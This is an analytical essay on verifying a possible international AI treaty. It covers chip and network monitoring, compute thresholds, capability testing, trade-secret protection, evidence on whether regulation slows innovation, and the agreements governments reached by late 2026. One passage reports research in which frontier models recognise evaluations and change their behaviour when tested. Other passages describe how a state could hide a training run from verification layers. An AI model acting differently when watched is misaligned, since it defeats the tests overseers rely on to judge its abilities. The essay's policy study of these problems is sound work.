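The chip itself could keep the most detailed record. Secure boot, a security feature, is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved basic software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model, and inspectors could compare the certificates with the developer's declaration. But chip security has a poor history. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's broadly similar technologies. A hardware flaw might require replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

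Some designs also make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a licence. This would enforce a treaty as well as verify compliance, whereas the IAEA cannot remotely shut down a reactor. But many governments would refuse to let a foreign authority switch off their computers. Europeans were alarmed when the US government cut off access to a single company's models.

Network taps do not rely on data reported by the chip itself. A tap would copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, and trusted computers would check whether the sample matched the declared work. The samples would have to be small, since a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to reconstruct a whole training run reliably from such data. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers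 would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to fit them.

The third layer combines sensors with a spot check. The developer saves copies of its model during training, and inspectors pick a few stretches of the training at random and run them again. If the declaration is accurate, they should get nearly the same result. Small differences are normal, because chips can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The sensors help show whether the data centre did anything else.

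This second step resembles material accountancy. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and sensors show that all of them ran for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares a training run of 10^25 operations. Chips never work at full speed all the time, so inspectors must estimate how much of their capacity went into useful work. At 40 per cent, the run accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, nearly all of the total. But if a skilled team could have reached 50 per cent, it accounts for only 5.6 million, and 23 per cent of the data centre's time is unexplained. As with plutonium stuck in a plant's equipment, the gap may have an innocent explanation, and inspectors would need other evidence to find out.

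Evidence of a violation might come from employees. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that every relevant employee should regularly visit an office that inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. Rewards and offers of asylum could also encourage people to report violations. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only 20 people knew. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but colleagues share the same loyalties and fears. The number of people involved may also fall as AI does more of the work.

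Interviews depend on employees revealing something without meaning to. Inspectors used them in South Africa after it gave up its bombs, though the government there cooperated. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can monitor another state without its consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Their work can also help states that have no strong agency of their own. A third country might reasonably trust the United States and China to watch each other, but it would have trouble assessing an accusation if the accuser refused to reveal its sources.

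The paper calls the six layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic. Three layers that each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation would together catch it 88 per cent of the time if they failed independently. But a government that kept a project to a few loyal employees would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably make spying harder too. The technical layers also all need computers that both sides trust. Six layers are still much better than one, because hiding from one method can create evidence for another. A state that built a data centre underground to avoid satellites, for instance, would need builders and suppliers who might talk.

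### How long the technology might take

The methods that would give a treaty's inspectors the most information about what chips are doing are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that mechanisms built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to be present in enough chips. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari rates physical inspections and basic power monitoring as usable now, and a chip register and simple location checks as achievable in the near term.

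Some of this delay reflects a lack of effort. Baker and colleagues report that a leading family of verification devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, which would buy fewer than 140 H100s. More money might shorten the research, but it would do less to speed up the replacement of old chips.

A determined state could probably break any single device in its possession, as critics sometimes point out, but nuclear safeguards have the same limit. An IAEA seal reveals tampering but does not prevent it, and Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim for the same kind of assurance. A state with an advanced laboratory might alter one chip without leaving an obvious trace, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The greater danger is a flaw that a manufacturer builds into every chip, so inspectors would have to examine designs and factories as well as data centres.

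### A limit of 10^26 operations

Counting chips works best when a dangerous model needs a lot of them. Suppose a treaty requires inspections for any training run above 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of an H100, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40 per cent use. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it does 3.1 × 10^21. The run therefore needs:

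**10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips**

That many H100s would cost nearly $1 billion and draw over 20 megawatts, so inspectors would have plenty to look for. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, the chips, money and power needed for a model of the same ability would fall quickly, even if chips became no faster or cheaper.

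| Years later | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days | Cost at $30,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | $960 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | $160 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | $27 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | $4.5 million |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 25 | $0.7 million |

After two years, the developer needs about 900 chips. That is fewer than the "thousands" the six layers are meant to monitor and not far above the 750 at which America's new export rule applies. The unexplained time in the sensor example would be enough for the whole run. After four years, about 75 gaming cards would be enough. Nobody knows whether the sixfold rate will last that long or holds for every ability, so the later rows are only an illustration.

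The amount of material needed for a bomb has not fallen in a similar way. At the same rate, the 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb would have shrunk to less than 170 grams in two years, but the IAEA has used its figure of 8 kg for decades.

A treaty could let a technical committee lower the limit on computing over time, since the treaty's members could hardly negotiate a new limit every year. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold, though one proposal that Ansari mentions would raise it to 10^26. The treaty committee would have to divide its limit by about six each year to keep covering models of the same ability. By the third year, inspectors would be looking for clusters of 150 chips, which many universities and ordinary companies might have.

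Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can keep an ability out of reach indefinitely. They think inspections should concentrate on the newest and most capable models, so that governments can understand a new danger and prepare defences before it spreads. This aim is much more modest than that of nuclear safeguards, which are meant to keep most states from ever having a bomb, but it could still be valuable. On the figures above, defenders would have two years between the first billion-dollar model and a $27 million copy, and they found thousands of software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview in far less time.

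### Testing what a model can do

A treaty could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, however little computing went into it. Inspectors would then need to test models, and Rost (2026) thinks the comparison with the IAEA fails at this point (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges or measure the isotopes in a sample without being as good a physicist as the people who run the plant. A test of an AI model can show that it has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack, it may be unable to, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

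The model may also behave differently during a test. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and he notes that recent models can adjust their behaviour when they recognise one. Full access to the weights does not solve this, because nobody can yet determine a model's abilities by reading them.

This is a serious problem for a treaty that simply bans dangerous models. It matters less if the treaty specifies which tests developers must run and what they must do when a model fails. Inspectors then need only establish that the developer tested the right model and reported the result honestly, which the first two of the four checks are meant to do. The tests might still miss something, but all the parties would know what they had agreed to.

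A treaty could also use computing power to decide which models get tested, and the results to decide what happens to them. A low limit would then do less harm to ordinary developers, because crossing it would lead to a test rather than a ban. A low limit would also require many more tests.

### Trade secrets under inspection

Developers have good reason to fear inspectors. A frontier model can be very expensive to train, and a rival with a copy of the weights would get most of the benefit without paying for the training. A rival could also learn a lot from the training code, which takes up far less space than the weights. If American inspectors entered a Chinese data centre, or Chinese inspectors entered an American one, both governments would assume that some of the inspectors were spies.

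The chemical industry had similar worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and allows international inspectors into ordinary commercial plants. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes its "challenge inspections", which can begin within 12 hours of notification if one member suspects another of a violation. The Convention balances this with "managed access" rules, which let the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that inspectors learn nothing else about the company's products.

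Chemical weapons inspections are an encouraging but incomplete precedent. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, and companies have tolerated them. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access would work during a real dispute. A chemical sample reveals less than a model's weights, since a company that obtained the sample would still have to work out how to make the product.

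For AI, the equivalent of a limited chemical analysis is a test that produces only a short answer. Baker and colleagues describe one way to do this:

1. The inspectors supply and guard a small group of computers, so they can trust the results.
2. The developer controls the room around the computers and everything that leaves it, so it can trust that its model stays inside.
3. The developer loads the model, and the agreed tests run.
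4. Only a result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, so nobody could smuggle them out in a one-word answer or even a report of a few thousand characters, although such a report might reveal part of an algorithm. Another method, Confidential Computing, uses security features in the chip to keep the model secret from the testers and the test questions secret from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Confidential Computing relies on a kind of chip security that has often failed, so the guarded room looks safer for a test between rival states.

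Short answers protect secrets but make it harder to resolve a suspicion. If a model fails a test, the developer will want to know why, and if it passes, other states may wonder whether the test was too easy. Baker and colleagues would let inspectors ask for more when they find something odd, starting with questions to the developer and going as far as examining its code directly. A developer could avoid the most intrusive steps by clearing up the matter early.

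Inspections would also reveal where the data centres are, which could make them easier to attack, and the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites has probably added to this concern. But large data centres are hard to hide anyway, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspections could also expose users' secrets. To check how a developer uses its models, inspectors may need samples of what people typed, which could include medical records or classified documents. Developers could keep these samples for only a few days, or large customers could store their own and produce them on request. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably refuse even these arrangements. If a treaty exempted their data centres, as the NPT exempts the nuclear-weapon states' military programmes, inspectors could not check what the chips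 inside were doing.

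## Whether strict rules slow innovation: data protection and nuclear power

Even a treaty that inspectors could verify might hold back innovation too much. This objection combines the claim that a state with strict rules falls behind rivals that have none with the claim that strict rules slow down everyone who follows them.

Suppose a safety test delays each new model by three months. If only American developers must run it, Chinese developers gain three months on them. If a treaty requires the test in both countries, neither side gains on the other, but people everywhere wait three months longer for the next model. Somebody who worries only about falling behind rivals therefore has a reason to want a treaty, provided the rivals would comply with it.

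### Trump's two objections and Singapore's reply

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI developers to slow down together, and several of his competitors agreed. President Trump responded that he worried about losing America's edge to China, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that he also warned on social media that more "guardrails" could undermine the American lead. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and put its lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

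A small lead makes this argument stronger. Published Chinese models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to ten months, depending on the measure, so a three-month delay for American developers alone could use up much of that lead. If China accepted the same delay, the lead would stay about the same. Amodei shares Trump's concern about acting alone but draws the opposite conclusion. In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he says one company slowing down would not be enough and asks for common standards among democracies and negotiations with China.

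Trump has also objected to rules that would bind everyone. He told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The American broadcaster VOA reported that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and vowed not to let rules destroy the technology's potential. China's signature on a treaty would not answer this objection, because the rules would just hold back Chinese developers as well.

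Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, took the opposite view at the UN four days after Trump's speech. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes and, once it leaves its own neighbourhood, traffic lights that everyone understands. He said shared rules give countries the confidence to "move faster".

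He may be right about some rules. A hospital might buy an AI agent sooner if it trusted the safety tests, and a developer would rather meet one standard than thirty. But a ban on training models above a certain size would not speed up work on those models. Whether rules speed up an industry or slow it down depends on what they require, and earlier laws are a better guide than the comparison with cars.

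### Venture capital after the GDPR

The best evidence on strict digital rules comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with Europeans' personal data and sets a maximum fine of 4 per cent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares the change in the number of monthly venture capital deals in the EU after the law took effect with the change in the United States, using data from January 2014 to April 2019. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally, such as a worldwide boom. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) gives the main results.

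| European deals | Fall in monthly number relative to the US |
|---|---|
| All ventures | 26.1% |
| Ventures that rely heavily on data | About 31% |
| Ventures up to three years old | 30.3% |
| Early-stage deals | 34% |

The fall was largest in the first six months, and part of it lasted through the next six. The data end there, so some of the effect may have been temporary caution about an unfamiliar law.

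A relative fall also does not show how much investment disappeared. Imagine that Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month, and that investors then moved 15 of the European deals to America. Europe would have 85 deals, 26.1 per cent fewer than America's 115. The study's result would be the same even though the total number of deals had not changed. This is an extreme case, because the American market is much larger than the European one and would grow by a smaller percentage. The study found similar effects when it compared Europe with the rest of the world, but it cannot show how much of the money was invested elsewhere and how much was not invested at all.

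Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, looked at which investors had pulled back. European deals led by American investors fell by about 21 per cent relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by European investors fell by about 13 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compares industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use less. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent.

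The investors who could most easily invest at home instead therefore seem to have withdrawn most. This fits the claim that a state loses business when it regulates alone. If the United States had passed the same law, American investors would have gained less by staying at home, though some might have stopped investing in data-heavy businesses altogether.

### The missing apps

The GDPR covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, so app developers could not avoid it by moving. It therefore worked rather like a common rule for them, which makes its effect on apps better evidence about whether rules slow innovation for everyone.

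*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2 per cent. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022) adds that the apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only 3.3 per cent, so most users would hardly have missed them.

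The apps that nobody launched are probably a greater loss. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so a costly law discourages successful apps as well as failures. The number of new apps that became popular fell by more than 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of the market, the paper estimates that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they get from apps. This figure does not include what they gain in privacy.

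In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), researchers argue that Google itself removed many of the apps. The company had begun clearing out old and poor-quality apps at about the same time, and the total number in Apple's store barely changed when the law took effect. This is a strong objection to the finding about disappearing apps, but a weaker one to the finding about new apps, because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply.

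The GDPR may not have caused the whole fall in new apps. The number had started to drop before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for it or because the market was filling up. Janßen and colleagues had no comparable group of apps outside the law's reach, so they could not test which explanation was right. Their survey of 650 German developers does provide direct evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

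### From apps to frontier models

These results do not transfer easily to AI safety rules, because a fixed cost matters most to a business with little revenue. If legal advice costs €5,000, a programmer whose app would earn €3,000 will give up. A company that spends $1 billion on chips could spend $10 million on safety tests and add only 1 per cent to that cost. A delay would probably matter much more to the company than the cost of the tests.

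The two kinds of law also restrict different things. The GDPR limited the use of data that many apps relied on for revenue, while the AI Act mostly requires developers of the most capable models to test, secure and report on them. A treaty that capped training compute would be closer to the GDPR because it would restrict something developers need. Neither set of GDPR studies measures a danger that the law prevented, so neither can show whether a safety rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

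The studies support the worry that AI rules could put newer companies at a disadvantage. After the GDPR, young ventures lost more investment than European ventures as a whole. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which established companies use regulation to hold back newer rivals. A high compute threshold would spare most start-ups at first, but if regulators lowered it to keep up with more efficient training, small developers would face rules that governments had designed for large companies.

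There is still little research on AI regulation itself. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare the growth of patenting before and after several EU laws. It counts a patent as high quality if the applicants come from more than one country or the inventors come from at least three countries.

| Law and technology | EU, all patents | US, all patents | EU, high quality | US, high quality |
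|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, privacy technology | +22.6% | +47.4% | +70.9% | +44.2% |
| AI Act, core AI | +97.9% | +78.6% | +126.7% | +104.9% |

The comparison shows no harm to European inventors from the AI Act, but it dates the change to 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, and has only that one year of post-change data. The duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The EU also launched a €43 billion programme for its chip industry during this period, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of regulation. For the GDPR, the paper counts patents in fields such as encryption, which a privacy law might well encourage, rather than in the advertising-funded services that the law was more likely to hurt.

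Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains only 1.7 per cent of the gap between European and American research spending as a share of the economy, far less than fragmented capital markets or the mix of industries. However, they measure regulation with a general index of product-market rules, which is weak evidence about the effects of digital law. Their results are a reason not to blame regulation for all the problems of Europe's technology industry, but they do not show that strict AI rules would do little to slow innovation.

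*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents for AI medical devices after the EU announced the Act. This study also measures the effect of an announcement rather than of rules in force. Companies had little reason to change their products years before the rules applied, particularly while the details were not final.

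### Why reactors became expensive

Critics of regulation often point to nuclear power as an industry that safety rules ruined. American reactors from the 1980s cost several times as much to build as those from the late 1960s, after adjusting for inflation. Two newer reactors at Vogtle in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

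Safety rules explain part of this. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American regulator required changes to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Each month of delay also added interest to the builders' loans. But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive.

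Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed the construction costs of American nuclear plants in a 2020 study. Indirect expenses, such as engineering and the supervision of workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers at recent sites were also much less productive than the industry had assumed, by a factor of up to 13. Regulation may have caused some of these expenses too, since stricter inspections require more supervisors and paperwork, so the study does not give a single figure for regulation's share.

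Other countries had different results. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. In South Korea, the cost per unit of capacity fell by about half between the first reactors in the 1970s and those of the 2000s. The country built the same few designs repeatedly, with experienced companies and a steady flow of orders. Critics replied that the study left out interest during construction and relied on Korean figures that nobody had independently audited. South Korea also had a scandal in 2012 and 2013 over forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so some of what kept its costs low may not be a model for other countries.

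Comparing South Korea with the United States is still useful because IAEA safeguards cover all of South Korea's nuclear material but only selected civilian plants in the United States. If safeguards made reactors expensive, reactors should cost more in South Korea than in the United States, but they cost less.

### What nuclear safeguards cost

Nuclear safety and nuclear safeguards are separate systems. A national regulator decides how thick a reactor's walls must be and whether the plant may open. The IAEA publishes safety standards, but the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves the licensing of power stations to each state. IAEA safeguards inspectors check where the nuclear material is.

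The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards is roughly €150 million a year. The world's reactors produce about 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so the cost is:

**€150 million ÷ 2,700 million megawatt-hours ≈ €0.06 per megawatt-hour**

A household that used 3 megawatt-hours a year, all of it from nuclear power, would pay about 17 cents for the inspectors, less than a thousandth of the cost of its electricity. The true cost is higher, because governments and operators pay for their own accounting and some states give the agency extra money. But even a cost ten times as high would hardly affect whether a company built a reactor.

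Inspections also take up operators' time, but the IAEA's standard agreement limits how much. For a reactor, the maximum is 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year, and most need far fewer. For a plant that handles plutonium, it is 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year, where *E* is the plant's plutonium stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant like Japan's Rokkasho, with a throughput of 8,000 kg a year, could have up to about 2,700 inspector-days, or about nine inspectors working full-time. Such a plant may also have to stop production for its annual stocktaking.

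The agreement thus puts most of the burden on the few plants that pose the greatest risk. It also requires the agency to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development. Under an AI treaty, most inspectors could similarly go to the largest data centres.

### Does the nuclear case count against a treaty?

The history of reactor costs gives some reason to object to certain national rules, especially rules that change while a project is under way. It gives little reason to object to international inspections, because leaving the NPT would not make a country's reactors noticeably cheaper.

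But the NPT costs power companies little because it prohibits bombs, which they do not sell, whereas an AI treaty might limit the models that developers sell to hospitals, programmers and banks. The low price of nuclear safeguards suggests that checking compliance with a rule can be cheap compared with the industry it covers, but not that the rule itself would be cheap. Checking AI could also cost far more if it meant replacing millions of chips.

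A common rule also makes mistakes harder to notice. South Korea built cheaper reactors, which is partly how people know that American ones need not have cost so much. If every country had followed the American approach, critics would have had no such example. A worldwide limit on AI would remove the same kind of comparison, so an overcautious rule might last for decades. This is a good reason to let countries try different rules for ordinary risks, but a weaker one when a single country's failed experiment could cause a catastrophe everywhere.

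The NPT also promises its members peaceful nuclear technology, so for them the treaty could speed up the spread of that technology. The IAEA helps poorer members treat cancer with radiation and control insect pests, for example. India stayed out of the treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974. It lost most of its foreign suppliers until 2008, and at times ran its reactors well below capacity because it was short of uranium.

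The promise has limits even for members. Suppliers have been reluctant to share enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can also produce bomb material. South Korea, one of the world's largest producers of nuclear power, has for decades needed American consent to enrich or reprocess material covered by its agreement with the United States. These restrictions have probably held back peaceful nuclear technology more than inspections have. An AI treaty would face a worse version of this problem, because the same model can find software flaws for both defenders and attackers.

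### Forgone benefits and avoided harm

A rule is worth its cost if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the benefits it delays. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of new AI models, *d* the delay in years, *H* the damage from a catastrophe and *p* the amount by which the rule lowers its probability. Ignoring everything else, the rule is worthwhile if:

**p × H > d × B**

If new models are worth $1 trillion a year, a rule that delays them by three months costs $250 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, the rule has to lower its probability by at least half a percentage point to justify the delay. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, so people who agree about the costs of regulation can still disagree about a treaty. Trump seems to think the probability is close to zero. At the UN he compared people who warn about AI to people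 who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

Losing the benefits of a technology can cause deaths as well as financial losses. When Germany closed nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011, coal plants replaced much of their output. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The individual victims are hard to identify. If an AI rule delayed a new drug by a year, the patients who died waiting for it would be just as hard to identify, and politicians would find them easy to ignore.

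The harm from weak rules can fall on people who had no say in them and gained nothing from the technology. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread across much of Europe, and restrictions on some British sheep farms lasted until 2012, though the farmers had never used Soviet electricity. Similarly, a country without an AI developer would share the damage from an AI catastrophe but receive almost none of AI developers' profits.

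A treaty would spread these burdens differently from a national law. The host states and their developers would lose the most revenue, while people abroad would gain much of the added safety. Users everywhere would wait longer for better models. Countries that rely on free open-weight models could lose the most relative to their means if the treaty restricted those models and offered nothing in return. If it offered supervised models or computing power in exchange, the host states would have to supply these in addition to bearing their losses from the limits.

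## What governments have agreed on AI so far

By December 2026, governments had produced a human rights treaty and a joint appeal by leaders, and the United States and China had begun a dialogue. No government had accepted an international limit on frontier models, with or without compensation.

| | Council of Europe convention | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | US-China dialogue and incident channel |
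|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Opened for signature September 2024 | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| **Who is in** | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | The United States and China |
| **Binding?** | Yes, once in force | No | No published binding text |
| **What it asks for** | Measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Testing, shared standards, and a look at creating an institution | Talks, and contact about incidents |
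| **Who checks** | Each party's own oversight body | Nobody | Nobody |
| **On breach** | The parties negotiate | There is no duty to breach | No stated consequence |

### A human rights treaty that covers AI

The Council of Europe began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, is separate from the EU, but its 46 member states include every EU country. A framework convention sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols.

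In the text that the Council of Europe (2024) published, each party (a state that has ratified the treaty, or the EU) undertakes to:

- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and protect elections and courts from it
- make sure that people have enough information to contest an AI system's decision about them, and can complain to an authority
- assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, with tests before first use "where appropriate"
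- consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights

If a government office used AI to refuse someone a benefit, for example, the treaty would require that the person could find out why and challenge the refusal. The treaty provides much less protection against the dangers of frontier models. It has no threshold for training compute and no specific duty to keep weights secure. Its general duty to reduce risks could cover a model that helped someone make a pathogen, because such a model would threaten many people's right to life, but each government decides what that duty requires.

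The Council of Europe (2024) adds in an explanatory report that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights, and that parties can meet many of its duties through existing laws or even non-binding measures. A country with good privacy and anti-discrimination laws could therefore join and change very little.

### Private companies and national security

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, which include nearly every frontier developer, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations. Norway will apply the duties directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

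This choice was a compromise. The United States and some other governments wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, while the EU wanted it to cover companies too. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty deals with public authorities and companies.

The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies whatever kind of organisation does the work, so it could cover a private contractor. The treaty says exempt activities should still respect democratic institutions and international law, which already binds states.

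This exemption could leave much of what matters about frontier models outside the treaty. The American government already treats such models as a matter of national security, as the June order against Anthropic showed. A government could argue on the same grounds that its most capable models are exempt.

The treaty also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An escaped model that read people's private data might meet that condition. The parties' duty to share information about risks covers even exempt research. If the treaty had been in force in June 2026, with the United States and Australia as parties, the American government would have had to share what it knew about OpenAI's intrusions into Australian websites. But the duty applies only "as appropriate" and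 has no deadline, so Australia might not have learned of the intrusions any sooner.

### No inspectors and no penalties

The treaty creates no international inspectorate. Each party names its own oversight body, which must be independent and have the powers and resources to do its job. Each party also reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and again after that. The conference can make recommendations. Parties that disagree about whether one of them is complying with the treaty must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty sets no penalty for a breach, and a party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

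People in the Council's 46 member states can also take violations of their underlying rights to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind their governments. That could help someone whom police wrongly identified using AI. It would do little to stop a developer from training a dangerous model, and the court has no authority over the United States or China.

### Why the treaty is not in force

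Signing a treaty shows that a government intends to join, but the treaty's duties bind it only after it ratifies and the treaty comes into force. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May and was still the only signatory to have done so in late October.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. The convention comes into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth ratification. It therefore cannot have come into force by December 2026. If four more signatories ratified before the end of that month, it would come into force on 1 April 2027.

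The United States signed on the first day, when Joe Biden was president, but has not ratified. Approval as a treaty would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Under the Vienna Convention's rules, a state that has signed but not ratified should not defeat a treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join, which is a very weak constraint. The negotiators left the rules for companies flexible partly to satisfy the United States, and this won them its signature but not its consent to be bound. Future negotiators should be wary of weakening a treaty to attract a host state unless that state has committed to ratifying the result.

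China cannot sign the convention because it did not take part in the negotiations. The Council opened them to outside states that shared its values, and 11 took part, including the United States, Japan and Israel. To join, China would have to wait until the treaty was in force and then receive an invitation, which any existing party could block. The convention may improve how European governments use AI, but it is very unlikely ever to bind both of the main host states.

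### The call of September 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, chose a much faster and looser form, an appeal, which they launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent.

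The statement remained open to other leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. One more country may have joined overnight, or the count may include Finland twice.

The call contains three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

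The first request is odd because a company cannot make a test legally mandatory for itself; only a government can do that, and the signatories did not promise to. The third is weaker than some reports suggested. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) describes a proposal that UN members should "work toward" an institution, and adds that Støre compared it to the IAEA. The call's text mentions neither the IAEA nor inspections. A government could meet this request by exploring the idea, even if it then decided against it.

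The institution described in the call would also have fewer powers than the IAEA. It would "enable" verification, which might only mean developing methods for states to use. It would also convene governments, but it would have no stated power to act against any of them. The call does not say which capabilities would trigger a meeting. It also does not directly ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out, although several heads of AI companies had asked for one that month.

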